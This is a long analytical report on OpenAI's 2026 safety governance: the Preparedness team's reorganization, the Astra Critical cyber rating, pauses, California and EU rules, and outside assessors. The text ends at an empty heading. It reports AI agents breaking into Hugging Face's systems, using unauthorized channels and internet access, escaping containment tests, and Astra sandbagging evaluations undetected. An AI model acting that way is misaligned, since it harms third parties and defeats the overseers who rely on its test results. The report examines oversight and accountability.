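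Chen gave two reasons for the merger. OpenAI was training models faster and releasing them more often, which had left it with "bigger coordination challenges around safety today than ever before". Chen also wanted safety staff to be involved earlier and more directly in decisions about models and launches. Calcalist reported that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, defended the company's restructuring in August in similar terms, promising "deeper integration" of research, safety, security and model development. The July merger and the change to the Preparedness team may well have been part of one reorganization, though OpenAI does not appear to have described them that way.

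The dates fit this reading. Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* mentioned that OpenAI still had a head of preparedness when news of Heidecke's exit came out. The newsletter dates his departure to the end of July, which is also when the Financial Times' sources say OpenAI disbanded the Preparedness team. Within a few weeks, the people doing preparedness work probably lost both their own head and the executive who had overseen their evaluations. Some of them could reasonably have felt that their team had ended, whatever the organization chart showed.

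The merger matters most for how disagreements are settled. If the lead for biological risk wants to delay a model, the researchers who trained it object, and Jain can't settle the matter, it goes to Glaese, who is responsible for both sides, and then to Chen, whose main job is research. By Chen's reasoning this is an advantage, because safety staff can raise a problem while the model is still in training instead of at a final check before launch. The Next Web also reports the critics' view that a safety team inside research has less independence and less power to block a product. Formal decisions under the Preparedness Framework go through the SAG, which gives an area lead another way to be heard, but the managers who settle these disagreements also decide the lead's budget, staff and promotion.

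None of this shows that OpenAI merged the teams to weaken safety. Gizmodo joked about how often OpenAI's safety leaders change, but found no direct evidence that the company was cutting safety procedures to release products faster.

### Who is head of safety now

Jain was "interim head of safety systems" in July and "head of safety" in OpenAI's August statement. The Next Web reported in July that the company was looking for a permanent replacement for Heidecke. OpenAI may have ended that search by appointing Jain, or the spokesperson may have shortened the title. Journalists had also called Heidecke "head of safety", so the shorter title alone is weak evidence of a promotion. The missing "interim" suggests one more strongly, but OpenAI was answering a damaging story about its safety team and would have had little reason to add that Jain's role was temporary.

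OpenAI still had a head of safety at the start of October. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, quoted Tomek Korbak, one of three safety employees OpenAI had just dismissed. Korbak said the head of safety had called him to a meeting and told him the company no longer trusted him. Neither Korbak nor Forlini named the executive. Jain probably still held the post, since a change would likely have made news after a summer of such stories, but the August statement is the latest clear confirmation.

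### Work that belongs to no single area

Much preparedness work does not fit neatly into any of the three areas. Until July, one person was responsible for all of it.

The Hugging Face incident shows how risks can combine. OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems while taking a cybersecurity test, so the incident involved a dangerous skill, a model acting without permission and a failure of containment. A cybersecurity lead can measure the skill, but alignment researchers have to assess whether a model will use it without permission, and containment depends partly on security staff.

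OpenAI's tests of Astra combined the first two. The company took the hardest tasks from the evaluation involved in the incident and added a chance to attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving the task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its normal safeguards, attempted an attack in 56% of the tests that simulated the original setting, and Astra never did. OpenAI hasn't said whether the cybersecurity lead or the alignment researchers were responsible for this test. Glaese, who ran alignment before also taking on safety, is well placed to bring them together.

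It is harder to tell who holds the areas that the framework covers without thresholds or no longer covers. OpenAI's companion document of May 2026 sorts the risks differently and adds two broad categories, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct or shut down a model. Neither category matches an area in the August statement. The last column below is an inference from the subject matter.

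| Risk | Preparedness Framework | Companion document | Most likely area lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear and radiological | Research category | Same group as biological and chemical threats | Biological and chemical |
| Long-range autonomy | Research category | Loss of control | AI self-improvement |
| Autonomous replication and adaptation | Research category | Loss of control | AI self-improvement or cybersecurity |
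| Sandbagging | Research category | Loss of control | None obvious |
| Undermining safeguards | Research category | Loss of control | None obvious |
| Manipulation | Removed in 2025 | Separate category, still exploratory | None obvious |

Sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test, is the most awkward risk to assign. No lead is clearly responsible for solving it, although they all have reason to want it solved because it could spoil the results in all three areas. Alignment researchers are the natural people to study it. One of them, Mikita Balesni, worked on alignment evaluations at OpenAI until the company dismissed him and Korbak.

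The companion document names no one as responsible for any particular risk. Its section on responsibility assigns legal compliance to two OpenAI companies, one for California's law and one for the European Union's rules, and refers readers to the Preparedness Framework for more detail.

Forecasting was part of the Preparedness team's job from the start. Each area lead can presumably forecast for their own area, and Scandinaro's research may amount to a long-range forecast for self-improvement. It is less clear who would notice that progress in one area was about to cause problems in another. For instance, a model that speeds up AI research could also shorten the time left to prepare safeguards for biology. Jain or the SAG could do this work, but OpenAI has not publicly assigned it to either.

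Responsibility for keeping thresholds consistent is better documented. Under the Preparedness Framework, the SAG oversees the whole framework, so it should notice if one lead treats a borderline result as High and another does not. The companion document lists who may propose changes to its own rules and puts OpenAI's legal staff in charge of the process. If nobody has replaced Scandinaro, the list no longer includes an officer whose main job is preparedness. It doesn't include area leads either, though OpenAI wrote it before the July change and may have revised it since.

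Safety cases are another shared task. A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use, and for a frontier model it would have to draw on every area of risk. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, offers early guidelines and describes safety cases as something the company was still building toward. Within days, OpenAI had dismissed Jasmine Wang, who had co-led the safety case program, according to *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, her open letter of October 8 with Korbak and Balesni. OpenAI accused the three of mishandling sensitive information, which they dispute. The letter does not name the other co-lead, who may now be running the program alone.

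The reports that OpenAI publishes at each launch also combine results from the risk areas. David Robinson wrote them for 12 launches before he resigned, The News International reported on October 4 (*OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*, 2026). In an essay for The Atlantic, he argued that OpenAI rushed from one launch to the next without leaving enough time for care. OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety practices. His successor has to gather results from three area leads, whereas until July he could have asked one head of preparedness.

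OpenAI has advertised for program managers to do some of this coordination. *Program Manager, Safety*, an undated job advertisement, says that OpenAI's Safety Systems group needs someone to "streamline our safety review process" and bring together contributions from research, product, engineering, legal and policy staff. A second undated advertisement, *Technical Program Manager, AI Safety & Safeguards*, lists "clear ownership of emerging risks" among the requirements for safe deployment. Program managers can make sure that every risk has an owner and that the owners meet their deadlines. They would not normally decide whether a biological result and a cybersecurity result deserve the same rating, because that takes technical knowledge of both fields and enough seniority to overrule an area lead.

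## How a dangerous finding becomes a decision

An area lead can report that a model looks dangerous but cannot decide how OpenAI responds. The evidence goes to the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), which makes a recommendation that the company's leadership accepts or rejects. The July 2026 change mostly concerned the people who produce the evidence. Much less is public about who now judges it, even for Astra, the first model OpenAI rated Critical.

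### From a test result to a release

Under the Preparedness Framework, testers write up a model's results in a capabilities report. The SAG reads it and decides whether the model has crossed a threshold, or asks for more tests. If the model has crossed one, staff write a safeguards report, which describes the ways the model could cause severe harm in the planned release, the protections against each, and how well they work. The SAG can then recommend going ahead, adding protections or narrowing the release.

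OpenAI describes the SAG as a "cross-functional group of OpenAI leaders", so its members presumably have other jobs at the company. Leadership can reject the group's advice, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions. A Critical model needs adequate safeguards during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it, so the review has to start during training.

| Step | The Preparedness team's part until July 2026 | Who is known to do it now |
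|---|---|---|
| Run the tests | Built and ran them | Presumably the three area leads, whom OpenAI has not named |
| Write the capabilities report | Compiled the results | Not public; probably the lead for the area concerned |
| Document the safeguards | Helped design them, along with other safety teams | Not public; probably teams under Saachi Jain |
| Review and recommend | Supplied evidence to the SAG | The SAG, whose chair is not public |
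| Decide | No formal part | OpenAI's leadership |
| Oversee | No formal part | The board's Safety and Security Committee, chaired by Zico Kolter |

The July change did not change who has the formal power to decide. It could still affect decisions, because the SAG and the leadership depend heavily on what the testers choose to measure and report.

As well as its oversight role, the board committee had the power to halt the release of a model it found unsafe, according to Fortune (2025). It had four members and was led by Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University. The Ukrainian news site InternetUA reported in September 2026 that the committee has the final say on releases such as Astra. Both descriptions fit the framework if management normally decides and the committee can overrule it. OpenAI does not appear to have said whether the committee reviewed Astra before its release.

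Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who helped develop the technique of training AI on human feedback, joined the committee on September 9. The committee is part of the board of the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation, which says the committee's authority covers safety practices across all of OpenAI, including the business. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He also wrote that outsiders should judge developers by behavior and results they can verify. OpenAI publishes test results but seldom shows how anyone weighed them, so the later steps of its procedure are hard to judge by that standard.

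### Who chairs the Safety Advisory Group

Sandhini Agarwal, who chaired the SAG in April 2025, left OpenAI in July 2026. The company does not appear to have named the current chair. Agarwal may have handed over the job before she left, since her one-year term should have ended in early 2026.

Agarwal left in the same month as Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, and Dylan Scandinaro reportedly gave up the preparedness job that month too. OpenAI therefore lost or reassigned three people who could have explained how it had settled earlier borderline cases.

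The chair's manager also matters, because if the chair reports to Jain, or to Mia Glaese above her, the person reviewing the evidence works for the same executives as the people who produced it. The SAG was still active in November. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese account of OpenAI's latest safety rules, reports that the group has a role in checking decisions and settling disputes over which incidents to publish.

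### How OpenAI rated and released Astra

OpenAI tested Astra in the first days of August. On the night of August 6, it concluded that it could not rule out Critical cybersecurity capabilities, and it announced this the next day. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would slow Astra's development, as the framework required, until it had the right safeguards. The Next Web's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk* suggested that no leading laboratory had previously slowed down because of what its own AI could do.

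A few days is a short time for the whole procedure, so the SAG may have met at short notice, or managers may have acted before any formal review. OpenAI wrote that test results and expert assessments "have led us to conclude last night" that the rating was possible, but it did not name anyone who took part. Neither that post nor OpenAI's posts on Astra of August 18 and September 1 mentioned the SAG.

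OpenAI paused only the work on Astra that fell short of its new security requirements. On August 18 a significant number of those activities were still on hold, while some training and testing went ahead. OpenAI committed in its framework to halt development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards. A strict reader could argue that all work on Astra should have stopped until the rating was settled. OpenAI can reply that it had specified new requirements and paused whatever did not meet them. But it wrote those requirements itself, in a hurry, and had never published a general standard for judging them.

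On September 1 OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating. It also wrote that Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm", which is the framework's condition for release, so the formal review was probably complete by then. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that the company would not give a release date that day. OpenAI released the model on September 3, exactly four weeks after the night of the first finding.

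OpenAI had also added a decision about internal use. Before employees could use Astra widely as a coding agent, the model had to pass alignment tests that could block its use, then go through a period of restricted access. Monitoring systems alert people who can stop a job.

OpenAI's Astra system card reports a problem that could undermine the first step of the procedure. When testers pushed Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on a test without the monitors noticing. This casts little doubt on Astra's own cybersecurity rating, because Astra can hardly have hidden the ability that put it in the top category. The problem matters more for a future model that scores just below a threshold. The SAG would have to judge whether the low score was real, and the monitors might not have caught a deliberate failure.

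OpenAI said on August 7 that it would work with government agencies and selected AI safety organizations to test Astra's capabilities. The results it published on September 1 to support the Critical rating came from its own evaluation.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while they were taking cybersecurity tests. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published on August 26, gives these dates:

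- **Late May:** an internal team saw an agent communicating through an unauthorized channel, and also saw cases of forbidden internet access.
- **July 5:** OpenAI opened a security incident after an outage. The leaders of the response did not know about the agents' communications, and the cybersecurity tests later resumed.
- **July 11–12:** agents broke into Hugging Face's systems.
- **July 16:** Hugging Face disclosed the attack.
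- **July 19–20:** an alert led OpenAI to the agents' activity, which it connected to the attack the next day.
- **July 21:** OpenAI disclosed its part.

Nearly eight weeks passed between the first observation and the alert. The framework's procedure starts with a test score, but in May the staff saw a model misbehaving in training. No threshold covers that, so the information had no obvious route to the SAG. OpenAI admitted that weaknesses in how it escalated early warnings had contributed to the incident. It promised clearer rules on when to raise a concern, which teams must respond, and who can stop a run or approve restarting it.

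The model mainly responsible was for internal research, so there was no upcoming release to force a full review. The tests also added to the danger, because OpenAI wanted to find out what its models could do and ran them with fewer safeguards than its public products have, and without the chain-of-thought monitoring it used on much of its other internal work. It later estimated that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in.

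In its account, OpenAI does not say which team noticed the behavior in May or which team ran the tests. Measuring cybersecurity capabilities was the Preparedness team's job, so its members may well have been involved in the tests.

### Who ordered the two-week pause

On August 18, the day it denied having disbanded the Preparedness team, OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and earns rewards for success. OpenAI's largest planned training run stayed on hold until August 28.

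OpenAI said it slowed down because of the Hugging Face incident and the early evidence about Astra. The dates suggest that the incident prompted the two-week pause. OpenAI described the pause in the past tense, and if it was over by August 18, it must have begun by August 4, at least two days before the company reached its conclusion about Astra. On September 1, OpenAI wrote that the pause had followed the incident.

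If so, the order may never have gone through the SAG, since the framework's procedure deals with dangerous capabilities and the order was a response to a security failure. OpenAI signed the announcement only in the company's name. According to Fortune (2026), its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, answered questions about the new measures, which suggests he was close to the decision but doesn't show that he made it. A pause this expensive would almost certainly have needed approval from the top of the company, whoever proposed it.

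OpenAI also gave less senior people the power to stop a run. The monitoring system should alert the safety, security and research teams within 30 minutes of finding something worrying. For the most serious alerts, those teams then have 30 minutes to show that the alert is a false alarm, or they must pause the activity. This is quicker than sending a report to a committee and does not depend on the Preparedness team.

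In response to the announcement, eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that OpenAI had admitted its rulebook was outdated and was rewriting all of it. OpenAI itself said, more mildly, that it would "evolve" the framework so that the safeguards for training and for release fitted together.

### The pause of September 20 to October 1

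A real breach tested the new alert system about a month later, on September 20, when an agent in training gained limited access to the internet. 日本時事新聞, citing OpenAI's report, wrote that the monitors detected this within 15 minutes and that a person began checking three minutes after that. OpenAI stopped the job two and a half hours later.

That is five times the 30 minutes allowed for the most serious alerts. OpenAI may have given this alert a lower priority, or the responders may have missed the deadline. Either would be a weakness, because the rule was meant for cases much like a model reaching the internet from a closed environment. Still, the monitors took minutes to catch the kind of behavior that had gone on for weeks before the Hugging Face break-in.

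OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1 while it looked for the cause and added two independent layers of protection. As far as the public record shows, it has not said who ordered the pause or who ended it.

The company has since built a central system, called Control Room, that can cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop, even if researchers haven't built a stop function into their own programs. But in September most of the delay came after a person had started looking at the problem, and a faster switch doesn't shorten the time people take to decide. OpenAI's other change does more to reduce that delay, because a job now stops automatically if the monitors detect that a model has reached the internet.

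OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on October 23, reports that the company used its strongest models to attack its own containment barriers, and that the models found new paths to the internet. OpenAI continues to run such tests.

### Safety cases and reviews between stages

On September 28, during the pause, OpenAI wrote that a developer should have to document its safety arguments before continuing reinforcement learning on a frontier model. Ideally, it said, the documents would amount to safety cases like those already used in industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

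A safety case would require OpenAI to give a good argument for carrying on, whereas with a capabilities report it can carry on as normal unless the evidence shows that a model has crossed a threshold. In May, for example, somebody would have had to explain why it was safe to continue training a model whose agents were ignoring their restrictions. But OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and was still working on a framework to turn the practices into rules. It has not said publicly who would have the authority to reject a safety case.

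On November 18, OpenAI described its safety reviews in *Managing frontier AI risk*. It divided a model's life into research, internal use and public release. A model must pass a review before it moves to the next stage, and the reviewers look at the safeguards as well as the model. 日本時事新聞 reported that the company may stop training or hold back the release if the evidence is insufficient.

The main addition is a general review before employees use a model for everyday work. At that point the model leaves its sealed environment and can reach the internet, the company's Slack messages and its source code. OpenAI calls this a major change in risk. Under the 2025 framework, only cybersecurity had a rule at the High level for large-scale internal use.

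These rules leave the SAG's role in reviews uncertain. According to 日本時事新聞, the group *may* check decisions at each stage, under the oversight of the board committee. That could mean the SAG steps in only for difficult cases, while someone else runs the ordinary reviews. Its role in disclosure is clearer. Any employee can propose that OpenAI publish an incident, and the SAG, which also advises on whether models are safe, settles any disagreement.

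### The Next Web's two claims

TNW considered it significant that OpenAI changed the team in July, before showing restraint in August. It also argued that the real test would be whether OpenAI announced its next pause or others discovered it. The known pauses of 2026 are relevant to both claims.

| When | What OpenAI paused | Main reason | How the public learned of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before July 22 | Internal use of a model built for long tasks | Actions its users had not wanted | OpenAI reported it as limited use resumed |
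| Late July | Research runs that could execute code or reach the internet | Hugging Face incident | OpenAI gave details on August 18 |
| Two weeks, probably starting by August 4 | Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | Hugging Face incident | OpenAI announced it on August 18 |
| From August 7 | Astra work that did not meet new security rules | Possible Critical rating | OpenAI announced it the same day |
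| Until August 28 | The largest planned training run | Stricter safety and security requirements | OpenAI announced it on August 18 |
| September 20 to October 1 | Training and evaluation of the most capable models | A research model reached the internet | OpenAI described it afterwards |

The order of events is weak evidence, because OpenAI was already showing restraint before August. Tarre (2026), in *OpenAI restores limited access after safety failures*, reported on July 22 that the company had paused and then partly restored internal use of a model that worked on tasks for long periods. Before restoring access, OpenAI replayed cases where the model had misbehaved and found that new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions. More pauses followed in late July, around the time of the reported change to the team.

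OpenAI had also begun reorganizing its safety work before it knew about the Hugging Face break-in. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) reported the merger of safety and research on July 11, eight days before the security alert, so OpenAI can't have planned the merger as a response to the break-in. The break-in is enough, however, to explain much of the restraint that came later.

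About a week after the reported change, people at OpenAI could still produce a finding serious enough to slow down the company's most important model. The second set of software flaws they used on Astra had become public between June and August, so they must have finished building that test around the time of the change or after it, rather than simply running one the old team had left them. This counts against the idea that the change crippled cybersecurity testing, though it does not show whether biology or self-improvement testing fared as well.

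OpenAI seems to have passed the test in TNW's other claim. Its next major pause began on September 20, and the public details, including those about the awkward two and a half hours, come from the company. It is less clear how soon OpenAI disclosed the pause. The timing matters because outsiders can ask what must happen before training resumes only if they learn of a pause while it is still under way.

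The test is also too easy, since it would miss a pause that OpenAI kept quiet and nobody discovered, or a case where OpenAI should have paused but didn't. In late May 2026, for example, staff saw agents breaking their restrictions, but the company did not pause and went on to run the tests that led to the Hugging Face break-in.

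## What outsiders can require and check

Neither California law nor the European Union's code of practice required OpenAI to keep a Preparedness team. Under the EU code, a company is expected to decide who is responsible for its most serious risks and tell the regulator. One of the code's provisions is in some tension with OpenAI's decision in July 2026 to put safety under research. The outside assessors OpenAI admitted in November mostly study how its models behave, and none is assigned to check who manages which risk.

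### California's SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), in force since January 2026, requires large developers of frontier models to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must explain how the company assesses and reduces catastrophic risk, and it must cover internal governance controls, as the law firm ZwillGen notes in its summary. The law doesn't prescribe specific controls. A developer could describe a central team, a committee or three area leads, and any of these would meet the requirement if the company worked as described.

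A developer that materially modifies its framework must publish the new version and its reasons for the change within 30 days. Giving staff a new manager doesn't trigger this requirement unless the framework described the old arrangement in enough detail that the move makes it inaccurate. A company that describes its organization vaguely therefore has fewer changes to disclose.

SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. This rule very likely covers OpenAI's denial that it had disbanded the Preparedness team. That is some reason to believe the denial, but not a strong one, because a prosecutor would struggle to prove a word as loose as "disbanded" false, and the penalty is small. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation, which is about 13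 minutes of OpenAI's revenue at the $40 billion annual rate that TNW reported in August.

According to the official digest reproduced in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. Summaries from before and after July could show whether OpenAI's assessments had become less thorough, but the law exempts them from public records requests. Legislators removed a requirement in an earlier version of the bill for yearly independent audits, starting in 2030, to check whether developers were following their own safety rules.

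Employees are therefore the most likely source of news about a change that made testing worse. A developer may not punish a covered employee for reporting a breach of the law, or a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. The employee may report to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate. The developer must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reports. An employee is covered if their job involves assessing or managing the risk of serious incidents, so a biology tester would still be covered after moving to another team.

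Outside researchers and journalists are not on SB 53's list of protected recipients. This gap matters because OpenAI dismissed the safety researchers Korbak, Balesni and Wang. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, wrote that OpenAI had reportedly checked their personal phones and found disappearing messages switched on in Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at the outside safety group Redwood Research. The three say they never gave confidential information to anyone outside the company. Whoever is right, an employee who wanted to describe the July change to an outside expert could not count on this part of SB 53. The researchers also argued that their dismissal would make safety staff afraid to raise concerns, according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026).

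### The EU code of practice

OpenAI has signed the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI. Artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) describes the code as one way for a company to show that it complies with the EU's AI Act, though a company may use other methods. The European Commission's power to demand information, get access to models or order recalls was due to begin on August 2, 2026, a few days after the reported change to the Preparedness team. Fines under the act can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual revenue, or about $1.2 billion on revenue of $40 billion.

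The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio, Schaake et al., 2025) covers systemic risks, its term for the large-scale dangers of the most advanced models. Signatories promise to define who is responsible for these risks at every level of the company and to give those people suitable staff, money, information and computing power. The Commission could therefore reasonably ask whether OpenAI's area leads have their own staff.

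The code separates four kinds of responsibility: overseeing how the company handles risk, owning the risks, supporting and monitoring the work, and giving assurance that it is adequate. It also describes an arrangement that the Commission will presume to be good enough. In it, a board committee oversees risk, while executives who run research or products own the risks their work creates and delegate parts of that responsibility to managers of particular subjects or products. Area leads for biology and cybersecurity would fit this model well, so the code gives little support to the idea that dividing the work by subject was improper in itself.

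The July merger of safety and research is harder to reconcile with the model arrangement, which also has a senior executive who supports and monitors risk management, including the risk assessments, and who does not run research or product development. At OpenAI, Jain reports to Glaese, whose job combines research and safety, so Glaese would not qualify. Jain might qualify if she is senior enough. If she isn't, OpenAI would need somebody else in the role, perhaps from its legal or security staff.

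OpenAI could comply with the code without such a person. A company that follows the code's model arrangement is presumed to comply, and one that doesn't can argue that its own arrangement works as well. OpenAI would have to make that argument to the Commission, whereas California's law would not require it to justify the reporting line.

| Question | SB 53 | EU code |
|---|---|---|
| Must the company have a dedicated team? | No | No |
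| Must it decide who is responsible? | It must describe its internal governance, in whatever form | Yes, from the board down to operational teams |
| Must it publish their names? | No | No |
| Must it disclose a change? | To the public within 30 days, if the change materially modifies its framework | To the Commission's AI Office, when it updates its framework |

The last row requires signatories to describe in their frameworks how they allocate responsibility, keep the description current and log the reason for each update. They must give the AI Office an unredacted copy of the framework within five business days of confirming it. The public may see only a summary. The AI Office could therefore know who took over biological risk in July, while everyone else relies on OpenAI's two-sentence statement.

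### OpenAI's published framework and the August arrangement

The Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI's May 2026 document for both sets of rules, does not openly conflict with the arrangement the company described in August, mainly because it contains little about the people who do the work. It leaves release decisions to the Preparedness Framework, whose formal procedure did not change in July.

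The only visible mismatch is that the document lists the Head of Preparedness among the officers who may propose amendments, and that post may now be empty. OpenAI could fill the post, leave the unused title in the document or delete the title. Deleting it would probably not be a material modification under SB 53, because other officers could still propose amendments. If it were material, and OpenAI made the edit at the end of July, the new version and its justification would have been due by the end of August.

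The EU's demand is harder to meet with a document this general. The May text identifies the company legally responsible in Europe but not the executive responsible for the risk of a biological attack. The unredacted version may well be more specific. If it named Scandinaro or described a Preparedness team under one head, OpenAI should have corrected it after July.

### The embedded assessors

On September 12, Sam Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI's systems. Constantin (2026) reported on September 22, in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, that the company had since set out four areas and seven principles for outside assessors, including one that gives OpenAI time to fix problems before an assessor publishes them. On November 16, OpenAI published *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with four organizations.

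| Assessor | What it examines | Form of the work |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behavior in AI | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| METR, a nonprofit evaluator | Misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures its own tests missed; a second study, agreed only provisionally, would test the monitors | METR sets its own priorities within the chosen run |
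| Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory | How well OpenAI's own tests catch deception, manipulation and cheating to earn rewards | Six weeks from early December; a public report |
| Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models | Problems visible inside models during training | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers; Goodfire publishes some of what it learns |

All four projects are about alignment and safeguards. None sets out to check the capability tests for biology, cybersecurity or self-improvement, which the area leads presumably run. But Transluce may read some of OpenAI's safety case documents, and could notice that nobody is responsible for part of an argument. METR could also find failures that OpenAI's tests missed, but it would have to work out whether the cause was a poor test or a gap between teams.

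Apollo had argued for wider scrutiny in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), writing that many risks depend as much on a company's procedures, controls and norms as on the model. Its example was how a company responds to concerning behavior. The Hugging Face incident supports this view, because an assessor who studied only a finished model would have missed the early warnings that OpenAI failed to escalate.

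The pilot OpenAI agreed to is narrower. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) lists four subjects: whether training encourages models to subvert controls, whether tests can provoke models into subverting them, whether models subvert them during internal use, and whether the models' reasoning would reveal it. On December 4, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, had complained about OpenAI treating the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training". If Meinke is right, even the question about internal use may go unanswered.

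The publication terms matter as much as the access. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence for a conclusion, but it can't ask for a redaction just because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect what readers can judge. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a further condition that Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If several employees told Apollo that no one had taken over a particular test since July, and OpenAI declined to confirm it, Apollo could report the refusal but might not be able to report that no one was responsible for the test.

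Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a different mix of terms. Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI covers the computing costs. Transluce has editorial control, but OpenAI approves the staff, sees the report before publication and can request redactions of non-public information. Transluce will have access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it cannot publish results about such models. That is a serious limit, because the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in was internal.

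However, the board's Safety and Security Committee will receive the complete, unredacted findings, and Transluce can take disputes about access or redactions to the committee. This gives the committee evidence that doesn't pass through the area leads, Jain or Glaese. For anyone worried about the reorganization, this may be the most useful part of the program, if the committee uses the evidence.

OpenAI can also ask assessors to delay publication, which is reasonable when a report would expose a flaw that attackers could use. But OpenAI could use the same power to delay a report until after the launch it covers.

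Critics said the program fell well short of Altman's promise. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the assessors seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's Slack messages. Apollo must involve OpenAI before it has a substantive conversation with any employee the company hasn't approved in advance. OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no established standards yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them. Transluce itself wrote that its access is not comparable to an employee's, and it plans a fuller assessment in early 2027.

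Mowshowitz was pleased that OpenAI had chosen credible partners when nobody was forcing it to, but thought Goodfire's part looked much like contract work. That seems fair, since Goodfire's help could make OpenAI's models safer without outsiders learning much about how the company manages risk.

### Letters from Congress and other official responses

Members of Congress were already questioning OpenAI before the Financial Times published its story about the Preparedness team. On August 3, MLex's *US Congress calls on OpenAI to explain AI security incident* (2026) reported that the Republican chairman and the senior Democrat of a House cybersecurity subcommittee had asked for a briefing on the Hugging Face incident. A week later, Representative Greg Casar led 28 members in demanding more information, according to his office's statement, *Casar Leads Demand for Information From Open AI About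 Security Incident* (2026).

OpenAI replied to Casar on August 31. Casar's office called the answer insufficient, and his follow-up letter seems to come closer to addressing the reorganization than anything else in the correspondence. In it, Casar (2026) complained that OpenAI still had not explained what rating it had given the models involved under the Preparedness Framework, when it had done so, and who had decided. He also asked whether the required safeguards had been in place before the test began. These questions concern the period before the team changed, but a full answer would show who made such ratings under the old arrangement, and outsiders could then ask who makes them now.

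The next letter, from 20 House Democrats on October 29, mostly concerned the three dismissed researchers and OpenAI's security failures. Citing The New York Times, the lawmakers wrote that two employees had warned executives, months before the break-in, that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives reportedly answered that testing had to move fast so that models could ship on time. If that account is accurate, the warning went unheeded while the Preparedness team still had its own head, so it is hard to blame the later change.

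The lawmakers also asked OpenAI to keep its pause on its most capable models until independent oversight was in place. If they meant the pause that began on September 20, it had ended four weeks before the letter, by OpenAI's later account. They gave OpenAI until November 13 to answer 11 sets of questions. A letter like this has no legal force, and a committee would have to issue a subpoena to compel a reply.

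TNW reported that Britain's regulator was monitoring the problem of rogue agents, which again concerns the incident more than the team. The OECD incident monitor did classify the team's reported end as an "AI Hazard", because losing dedicated oversight could plausibly lead to harm. Software generated that reasoning, and the site warns readers not to treat its entries as the OECD's official view.

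### Statements to investors

Outsiders may also learn about OpenAI's safety governance through its planned share sale. A company that offers shares to the US public must describe the material risks of the investment, and investors can sue over serious misstatements. OpenAI's risks would presumably include another break-in by its own models, or a Critical rating that delayed a product.

That wouldn't require OpenAI to name its area leads or explain what happened to a small team in July. The company could describe the board committee and the Preparedness Framework in general terms, much as it did in May. The message to shareholders that TNW reported in August was about revenue from business customers overtaking revenue from ChatGPT.

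## Whether risk assessment works better in one team or several

OpenAI's record does not clearly favor one team over several. The Preparedness team still had its own head when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and the finding that slowed Astra came about a week after he had reportedly left that role. A single team probably handles risks that span several subjects better. In most of the other disputes, time and senior backing seem to have mattered more than how the teams were organized.

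### The case for dividing the work

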